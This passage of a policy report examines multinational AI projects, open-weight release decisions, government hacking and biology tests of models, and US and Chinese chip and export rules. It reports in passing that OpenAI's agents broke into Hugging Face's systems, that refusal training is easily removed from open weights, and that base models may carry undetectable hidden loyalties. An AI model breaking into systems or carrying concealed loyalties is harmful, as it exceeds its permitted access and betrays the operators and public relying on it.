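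That trade is much riskier with AI. A country that waited nine years for a fair say over satellites lost some influence and revenue. If AI brings decisive power, the leader could gain it during the interim period and then ignore its promise. Forethought's draft treaty postpones the permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. The other members might have almost no leverage by then, so they should settle the permanent terms before they hand over their chips and researchers.

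### Votes, switches and keys

A country's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose four countries pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a project's costs, vote in those proportions and need two-thirds to decide anything. The largest can block every proposal, since the others have only 60 percent. The votes of the two smallest matter only when the 30 percent member is opposed, and then the largest needs both of them to pass a proposal. The two therefore have the same influence, although one pays twice as much as the other.

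Forethought's plan for AGI has a similar problem, because the United States might be able to outvote everyone else. It would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that obey the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to countries and companies. Company shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, enough to win a two-thirds vote by itself. Under the plan, major decisions would also need the consent of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty in its appendix mentions only the two-thirds vote. Without the founders' consent requirement, the allies might have no say.

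The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Every founder could switch off the data centres, and six of the nine would have to combine their keys to decrypt the weights. These safeguards would make a takeover slower and more obvious, but I doubt they would stop a determined host.

A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government whose soldiers occupied a working data centre might copy the weights, and engineers on the site could try to disconnect the switches.

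### What countries have built together so far

The most practical example of sharing is Apertus, an open-source model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. A non-profit, the Public AI Inference Utility, offers it to users around the world. Taylor and Tan list the suppliers that may run the model for a user's query: Amazon's cloud in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway, AI Singapore, and public supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Australia. If one withdrew, the others could keep running the model.

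Apertus shows that countries can share a finished model without a treaty. It is much weaker evidence that they could build one together, since the Swiss trained it themselves. Taylor and Tan, quoted in Open Forum's *Putting the AI into Asia*, warn that large private cloud companies can turn publicly funded technology into products faster than public bodies can. Amazon is already one of Apertus's hosts. Their *AI Multilateralism* proposes that a small coalition spend 36 months on shared projects such as biosecurity monitoring, which would test whether governments can run a project together before they attempt a frontier model.

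Another way to avoid treaties is to work through companies, as the alliance between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha does. Shareholders already have rules about who pays and who votes, and they can leave by selling their shares. The danger is that they sell to a foreign company. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo, a Finnish company that had used public European supercomputers before the American chip designer AMD bought it. Governments that put money into a joint company could ask for the right to veto such a sale.

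Countries could also train a model across several national centres, so that nobody has to build one giant site, but exchanging data between the centres can slow training. Suppose 4,000 chips in different countries train a 70-billion-parameter model and process 16 million tokens at each step. The step takes about four seconds, after which the centres must combine their changes to all 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 140 gigabytes, which takes 11 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. Training would take almost four times as long. If each centre instead trained separately for 500 steps before combining results, the delay would fall below 1 percent, though the model would be somewhat worse.

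France's supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are collaborating on methods of this kind, which let each centre keep its data on site. But in the simplest version, every centre holds a full copy of the model's weights, so any member can leave the collaboration and keep the model, and a thief only needs to break into the least secure centre.

### What made Airbus and CERN work

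Airbus began in the late 1960s, when separate European manufacturers were too small to compete with Boeing. Brookings attributes its success to having a company with its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers that placed binding orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

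An AI company would have a harder time securing customers than Airbus did. Airbus sold to a few airlines, many with close ties to their governments, whereas AI developers sell to hundreds of millions of people who can switch in minutes. Tan and colleagues cite data from July 2025 in which Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market even in France. The Brookings proposal would therefore rely on governments as buyers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so committing 1 percent of that would give the company €20 billion a year in revenue. This could work for software that runs railways or hospitals, but it won't win over people who already like ChatGPT.

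Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that the gap in the market is reliable AI, because valuable industries want AI they can control and trust. Control is a plausible selling point, but reliability is a less plausible one, since OpenAI and Anthropic had the best scores in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

Airbus also took until 2003 to deliver more aircraft than Boeing, 29 years after its first model entered service. A joint AI developer that needed even a fifth of that time would have to survive about six years of losses while the leading models pulled further ahead.

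CERN's task was easier in some ways because it had nothing to sell. According to Chatham House, CERN's members pooled money and expertise to build machines for fundamental science. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, writes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) that about 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries work on CERN's experiments. Countries with cooperation agreements must promise to use the results only for non-military purposes, and Ellis thinks this requirement was key to making CERN a global centre.

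No one could keep that promise with a general-purpose model, because a model that can help plan a holiday can also help plan a military operation. CERN's openness is also a problem, since releasing the weights of a powerful model may do harm that publishing physics results does not. Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore give partial members access only to less sensitive work. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* complains that the Commission's efforts fall far short of CERN and calls for a real pan-European research centre. Such a centre would be better suited to research on making AI safe and understandable, most of which members could publish, than to commercial frontier development.

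### National returns and leaving early

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want jobs and contracts in return. Airbus could satisfy them by having Britain make wings, Germany fuselages and Spain tail sections. Members of a joint AI project can divide up data collection, testing and adaptation, but only one or a few places can have the largest data centre. Brookings reports that EU countries already compete over where computers will be located and whose national champion will lead.

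Intelsat sensibly gave members contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies matched competitors on price and quality. Tan and colleagues similarly reject permanent national quotas. They also propose agreeing in advance on milestones and on how to close the company if it misses them, which would make it harder for a government to keep a failing project going to protect local jobs.

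A member may also want to leave. The British government left the Airbus project in 1969, before the first aircraft had flown. The manufacturer Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings under contract, and Britain rejoined ten years later. A member that left an AI project could do more damage if it took its chips with it halfway through a training run. The founding agreement could require departing members to leave their chips in place until the run ends, and let them keep the last finished model but no later ones.

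Publishing the weights would let any member leave without losing the model. It would also remove a good reason to stay, because a government could stop paying and still use every new version. Brookings would tie access to continued contributions, which solves this problem but requires members to keep the weights private. Partners could compromise by giving paying members each model a year before publishing it.

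### What the money would buy

The five biggest American technology companies are spending more than $700 billion in 2026, which matches the EU's €30 billion gigafactory budget about every 18 days. A joint project has to compete with one developer rather than all five, so a fairer comparison is with the average company, which is spending about $140 billion. The EU's budget, spread over several years, is about a quarter of what that company spends in one year.

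The "CERN for AI" plan has about the same budget. Its upper figure of €35 billion comes to roughly $14 billion a year, about a ninth of Leicht's estimate for a frontier developer. Brookings thinks that even an effort focused on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that existing European and national instruments can provide only tens of billions.

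Pooling existing machines would not close the gap, because countries other than the United States and China have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. The OECD essay describes people as a more promising resource, and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in those countries. That figure is less impressive because it includes people who come from those countries but work elsewhere, such as a Canadian or an Indian who has worked in California for 20 years and may not want to leave.

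The funding now on offer could therefore pay for good models some way behind the frontier, or for specialised ones. Middle powers that want a frontier developer would need roughly ten times as much.

### Two blocs that want members

Governments that want to build together also have to consider two larger groups. One is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and models. According to Brookings, it has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after France at first opposed it.

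China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July. Stan reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) that 29 countries signed its founding treaty. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among them. The treaty sets up an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai with broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. In November, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China had ratified the treaty and that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and building skills and capacity in developing countries, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

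Membership of one of these groups could restrict what a country builds elsewhere, even though neither group is a project to train a joint model. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June. The draft calls Pax Silica a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The obvious target is WAICO, which Kazakhstan joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a project involving only middle powers.

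Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would ever send the letter, so governments should not treat it as policy. The weakness it points to is still real, because Japan, South Korea and the EU, the natural partners in Brookings's plan, have all signed Pax Silica and all need American chips. They could lower the risk by buying chips before they announce anything ambitious, or by inviting American laboratories to take part. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which brings together supercomputing centres to develop large models for science, already includes American members. A project with American members would provoke less opposition from Washington, but it would also give the other members less protection against Washington.

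### One more developer or several fewer

MAGIC would replace every advanced developer in the world with one. Forethought's plan would do nearly the same at the frontier, but would allow smaller models below its limit. In 2024 Forethought judged that merging the West's leading projects would probably do more harm than good, and it presents its 2026 plan tentatively, listing abuse of power as a risk. Its main argument for the plan is that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than one government, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. This is a good reason to prefer the plan to an American government monopoly, but it does not show that the plan is better than having several competing companies under regulation.

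An Airbus for AI would add a developer near the frontier and remove some further behind it. If ten countries merged their developers, each two years behind the frontier, into one that was six months behind, the world would have nine fewer developers but one more that could replace an American or Chinese supplier for demanding work. A country that mainly fears losing access to the best models should welcome the merger, but one that mainly wants to support local languages and skills may be worse off unless its own team keeps enough money to adapt the joint model well.

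Ten national versions of one joint model would also be less independent than they look, because a hidden flaw or secret loyalty in the base model could pass into all ten. This could happen even though each country would hold its own copy and no partner could cut it off. A few members could guard against this by continuing to train a smaller model from scratch. The computing for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $35 million, about a thousandth of the "CERN for AI" budget.

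## Deciding when to release or rely on open weights

Every developer, including partners who train a model together, has to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Governments face the same decision as regulators, and most also have to decide, as users, whether to depend on weights that somebody else publishes. The two answers can differ. A minister might think that a Chinese company should never have published a certain model and still run the tax office on it, since refusing to use the model would not keep it from criminals.

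### What publication changes

A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up the monitoring and other controls that an API allows. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Refusals barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open models. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a safer version, but the old one stays in circulation.

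Open weights give users most of the control that the developer gives up. Nobody can read their data, raise the price, change the model that a working application depends on, or switch it off. Researchers can study the model's internals, as AISI does for some of its safety work, though they can't yet reliably find a secret loyalty in its weights.

Open models are also cheap. A long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. AISI puts the cost of the same test at $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for renting access to the models. Running the most capable open models at full capacity on one's own machines can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Most users therefore still depend on a cloud company, but they can choose among many.

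### How far open models trail

The best open models have consistently trailed the best closed ones, so closed models give some warning of what people will soon be able to download. Estimates of the lag differ by a factor of three.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
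| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 9 tests with published questions | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 tests with mostly secret questions | 8–10 months |

All of these estimates count back to the date when a closed model first reached the same level, so they differ mainly in the tests. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some that a data analyst could do and some that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from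 November 2025. AISI is less confident in this result because it has few such networks, but a model could well be good at single steps and still fail in a long attack.

The lag looks longer on secret questions than on public ones because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But the estimate from secret questions may be somewhat too high, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which don't always set the models up properly.

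The cyber estimates also span a jump in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before that jump. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October its successor, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, roughly when the jump happened. The lag may have grown because open developers were still working to match those gains.

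These figures all measure gaps that open models have already closed, but someone preparing a defence needs to know how long the present gap will last. In May, Epoch AI put it at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months. If open developers improve at that pace, they will take about twice as long to reach today's frontier as the four-month figure suggests.

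### How long defenders have

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". Any given AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce each year, so keeping it in a few hands for good would require more and more intrusive control over chips and software. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she therefore prefers to treat the first appearance as a warning and use the buffer to prepare.

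Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how fast the people at risk can act:

time to spare = lag + early access − time to find, fix and install

Early access is any head start that a closed developer gives defenders before its public launch. Suppose a hospital group and its suppliers need a month to find the weaknesses in their software with the new model, a month to write fixes and four months to install them on every machine. Without early access, they finish six months after the launch. If the lag before attackers can download an equally good model is seven months, they finish a month before attackers get it. If the lag is four months, they are exposed for two months, which a two-month head start would prevent.

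A careful government should plan on the shorter lag, because preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. Some attackers also won't wait for open weights, since states can build or steal models and criminals can try to trick closed ones. However, some of the danger arrives only after the weights have been out for a while. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within about a year, so attackers who want to avoid leaving traces with a cloud company have to wait longer than those willing to rent computing power.

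Publishing a security fix can help attackers. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Software makers that used to publish a fix and take their time shipping it now have to do both almost at once.

### What a release adds

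Anyone can misuse an open model, but criminals also use search engines, textbooks and closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. The sensible way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the danger with it minus the danger without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, assesses this by naming a specific threat, working out how large it already is and what defences exist, looking for evidence of what open models add, and considering how easily defenders could respond.

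The US government adopted this reasoning in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, compared open weights with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. This judgement was about the models of 2024, which could do far less than those of 2026.

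#### A cyber case: Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers jointly examined the model between those dates, and the American group, CAISI (2026), published the results on 23 July.

| | GLM-5.2 (already downloadable) | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of turning software flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | Far higher |
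| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was a clear but moderate improvement over GLM-5.2. In 41 tries on the test of software flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, which was running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest closed models did this in about half of their tries, so K3 did not make frontier hacking capabilities available to everyone.

K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, which is more worrying than the averages suggest. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent over ten attempts and 88 percent over twenty. Real networks usually have staff or software that would notice repeated break-ins, but the simulated one had neither. The added risk therefore falls mostly on small organisations with weak defences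 whose networks nobody monitors.

Defenders also got K3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both views are plausible, depending on who has to act. Firefox can send a fix to all its users within days, while a hospital scanner may run old software for years.

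On this evidence, publishing K3 was defensible but would have been safer after a few months of monitored access. Publishing a model that took over its target in half of its attempts would be much harder to defend.

#### A biological case: gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and let it search the web. OpenAI judged the release acceptable because the copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high biological risk, and at most slightly better than open models that people could already download.

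The same result for a stronger model would be less reassuring, because marginal risk compares each release with the one before. If ten successive releases each make attackers 10 percent more capable, each one looks harmless, but together they make attackers 2.6 times as capable. A government can avoid this problem by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2026.

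Defence also takes longer in biology than in hacking. The first Covid vaccine won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record, and vaccinating the world took much longer. No estimate of the open-weight lag is long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years at best. How much a model adds depends on whether the attacker mainly lacks knowledge or laboratory skill, and researchers disagree about this. But the possible harm is so large that even a small increase in the chance of an attack matters. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by a twentieth of a percentage point, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year.

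For open-weight models, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a better safeguard than refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such material, though it could use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering is far less practical for hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well already has most of the skills needed to break it.

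### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 was launched on 16 July, when both superpowers were having doubts about open weights. The next day, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that the world should encourage open source and sharing, though Webster notes that his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Some listeners nonetheless concluded that Beijing had decided in favour of open weights. On 22 July, Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that China's commerce ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) whether they could stop foreigners from downloading their weights.

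Beijing was thinking about keeping Chinese open-weight models inside China, while some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using them.

On 24 July, 25 companies, investors and foundations responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the letter, which does not mention China, the signatories argued that open weights let a hospital or factory choose a cheap model for a simple job, keep control of its data and avoid being tied to one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they said that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, that defenders need models of similar strength, and that relying on a few closed models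 would create single points of failure.

Many of the signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out servers. The companies that did not sign earn their money from closed models, so they have the opposite interest.

Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. He regards harmless open models as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not make anyone safer, because terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His argument is hard to dispute on misuse, but it doesn't address hidden flaws in Chinese models, which could harm the businesses that use them. A government could address those flaws by testing models for sensitive uses without banning the rest.

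Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories treated this as generally true. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, and wanted to settle the question case by case through testing. Moonshot went ahead and published K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

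### Tests, tiers and a safe harbour

Both sides left room for a compromise. The letter asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also welcomed industry proposals to test the strongest models from any country and exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. So far, the White House has only a voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks, which The Next Web reports covers certain closed models but no open ones yet. Open models need this review more, since a developer can still correct a closed model after release.

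A tiered rule could follow from the marginal-risk test and the length of the buffer:

| What the tests find | Treatment |
|---|---|
| No dangerous ability beyond that of existing open models | Publish at once |
| Better at hacking than any open model | Monitored access for some months, with defenders first, then publish |
| Serious help towards a pandemic weapon | Keep the weights private, or remove the ability and test again |

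For the middle tier, the delay should be as long as defenders need. K3's eleven days were far too short for the hospital group, which needed six months. But a delay makes customers who need to run the model on their own machines wait, and a small developer may run out of money.

The rule would be easier to accept with a safe harbour, a legal promise that a developer who follows set steps is not liable for what others later do with its model. Without one, a start-up might refuse to publish even a harmless model for fear of a lawsuit. The public would be harmed by any dangers the tests missed, so the protection should end if the developer hid results or skipped a test.

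National rules would still leave a large gap. If the United States delayed only American models, anyone could download an equally capable Chinese one, and the delay would achieve nothing. For the same reason, releases by the leading open-weight developer add the most risk, and in 2026 that developer is usually a Chinese company. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

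### Depending on Chinese weights

Chinese developers overtook American ones in open-model downloads in 2025. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese organisations accounted for about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American ones for just under 16 percent. Downloads are a rough measure, because an automated system may download the same file a thousand times and a ministry only once. Adaptations are better evidence of dependence. Stanford researchers reported in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that 63 percent of the new adapted models on the site in September 2025 were based on Chinese ones.

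Some national projects rely on open weights from foreign companies. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. It based earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen.

Any of these companies may stop publishing new versions. Meta's Llama models used to be a common foundation for this kind of work, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Meta nevertheless signed the July letter.

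Webster gives several reasons why Beijing has let Chinese companies keep releasing open models. The models earn China goodwill, bring customers to its cloud companies, put pressure on expensive American rivals, and suit start-ups that don't have enough chips to serve every user themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, because the government watches its own internet so closely, but cyberattacks on China might. The government could stop these releases, so its continued permission shows that it finds the present risk acceptable, though a single bad incident could change that.

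Users of Chinese weights also have to consider US policy. If the United States banned its companies from using these weights, a European software firm with American customers might have to replace the model in its product at short notice.

### What China's draft export controls would do

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft was open for comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, according to the commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026).

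According to the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any of three conditions: it used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The first condition would cover few open models. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the limit. The other two cover the models that foreigners most want. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed two trillion parameters, while DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

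"Restricted" here means that an exporter needs a licence, and how hard the licence is to get depends on how the model leaves China.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Licence needed, but automatic |
| Chinese company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, may be automatic |
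| Private copy on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Model trained on China's "core data" | Export banned |

The draft would therefore leave existing open models alone and allow new ones once companies file a form, so newspaper reports of a Chinese "AI ban" were wrong about open weights. Xinhua quotes the ministry's promise that companies could in practice export as soon as they file. In the first cases, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases, according to a 22 October report by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

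It would still change Beijing's position. Officials would know about every important release in advance, and they could slow one down by making the licence less automatic or stop one through the categories the draft bans outright. Those categories include "core data", a broad term in Chinese law for data that matter to national security or the economy, and AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The list also restricts technology for finding software flaws. A general model that is very good at hacking might fall under the malicious-code ban or the software-flaw restriction, and the ministry's explanation does not settle this.

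The draft is much milder than some options officials discussed over the summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes a range from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks also covered models not yet released. The draft is near the light end of that range, but it creates procedures that a stricter rule could use.

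Foreign governments should look closely at the exemption for APIs. Beijing would require permission for the kinds of access that a Chinese company can't take back, but not for API access, which the company can end at any time. That makes sense for China, but it means that the easiest Chinese AI to buy is also the least dependable. Members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with some technology exports, which gives countries a reason to join and to stay.

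### Preparing for the last free release

If Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights, a country that relied on them would fall another month behind the frontier every month. A country that was four months behind when they stopped would be 16 months behind a year later. This would hardly matter for translating forms or summarising court files, but it would cause problems for the country's cyber-defence agency much sooner.

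The computing needed to move to another open model costs little. The 1,000 chip-hours that a small adaptation project used in the earlier example cost about $2,000. The larger expense is staff to check that the new model is safe and works with everything built on the old one. Ten engineers at $150,000 a year would cost $375,000 for three months, nearly 200 times as much as the computing. Marland's $0.5 billion for engineers would pay for this work. The engineers could also keep verified copies of several developers' weights, store the local training data separately from any one model, and practise a switch every year, so that the country would own the parts that are hard to replace.

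Practice helps only while somebody publishes a good alternative. If everyone stopped publishing, the country would need a team that can train a model from scratch, though not at the frontier. Training Kimi K2.5 took slightly less compute than the 70-billion-parameter model in the same example, whose compute costs about $35 million, including experiments. If better methods keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a competent team could match K2.5 after 16 months for about $9 million in compute. Moonshot may have learned from stronger models in ways a newcomer could not, so the true cost might be several times higher, but still well within Marland's budget.

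## Restricting chips, model access and copying

Marland can train its own model only if somebody sells it the chips, and it can use the best American models only while the US government allows it. The United States can restrict chip sales, access to finished models, and copying by distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's draft export controls would give its government similar power over Chinese models. The American restrictions mainly target China, but they also affect developers in countries that the US government doesn't consider a threat.

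### How the rules count computing power

American rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The official limits are easier to compare when converted to H100s.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s |
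|---|---|---|
| Best single chip that China can get after case-by-case review (2026) | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Computing that a data centre can provide to Chinese customers without a licence (2026) | 12 million | 760 |
| Small orders outside the country caps, per buyer per year (2025, abandoned) | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Cap for most countries until the end of 2027 (2025, abandoned) | 790 million | 50,000 |

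### The AI Diffusion Rule

The two abandoned limits come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule was the first attempt to ration AI chips worldwide, and it also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

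The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, had a cap of about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and approved data-centre companies could import more. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for small orders, which would have covered nearly any university.

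With 50,000 H100s, a country could train the 70-billion-parameter example model in under four days, so the cap was high enough for a developer some way behind the frontier. But it was only half the size of a normal frontier cluster. American cloud companies could put up to 7 percent of their computing power in any one capped country, so a Polish developer that needed more computing power than the cap allowed would probably have had to rent it from them. The rule would have let AI use spread widely but made a new frontier developer very unlikely outside the group of allies.

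The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, records the decision. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to rescind the rule formally, and companies spent that time unsure which parts still applied.

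### What China can buy

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", so it normally refused them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100 but more and faster memory. Better chips, such as the B200, still face a presumption of denial.

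An exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers. For each product, it can ship China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached Chinese data centres, and Beijing is now the main obstacle. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in China or Hong Kong. China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside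 the mainland.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said that month that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, but it gave no reason. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

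### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips can rent them. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre abroad could therefore serve customers in countries to which shipping its chips required a licence.

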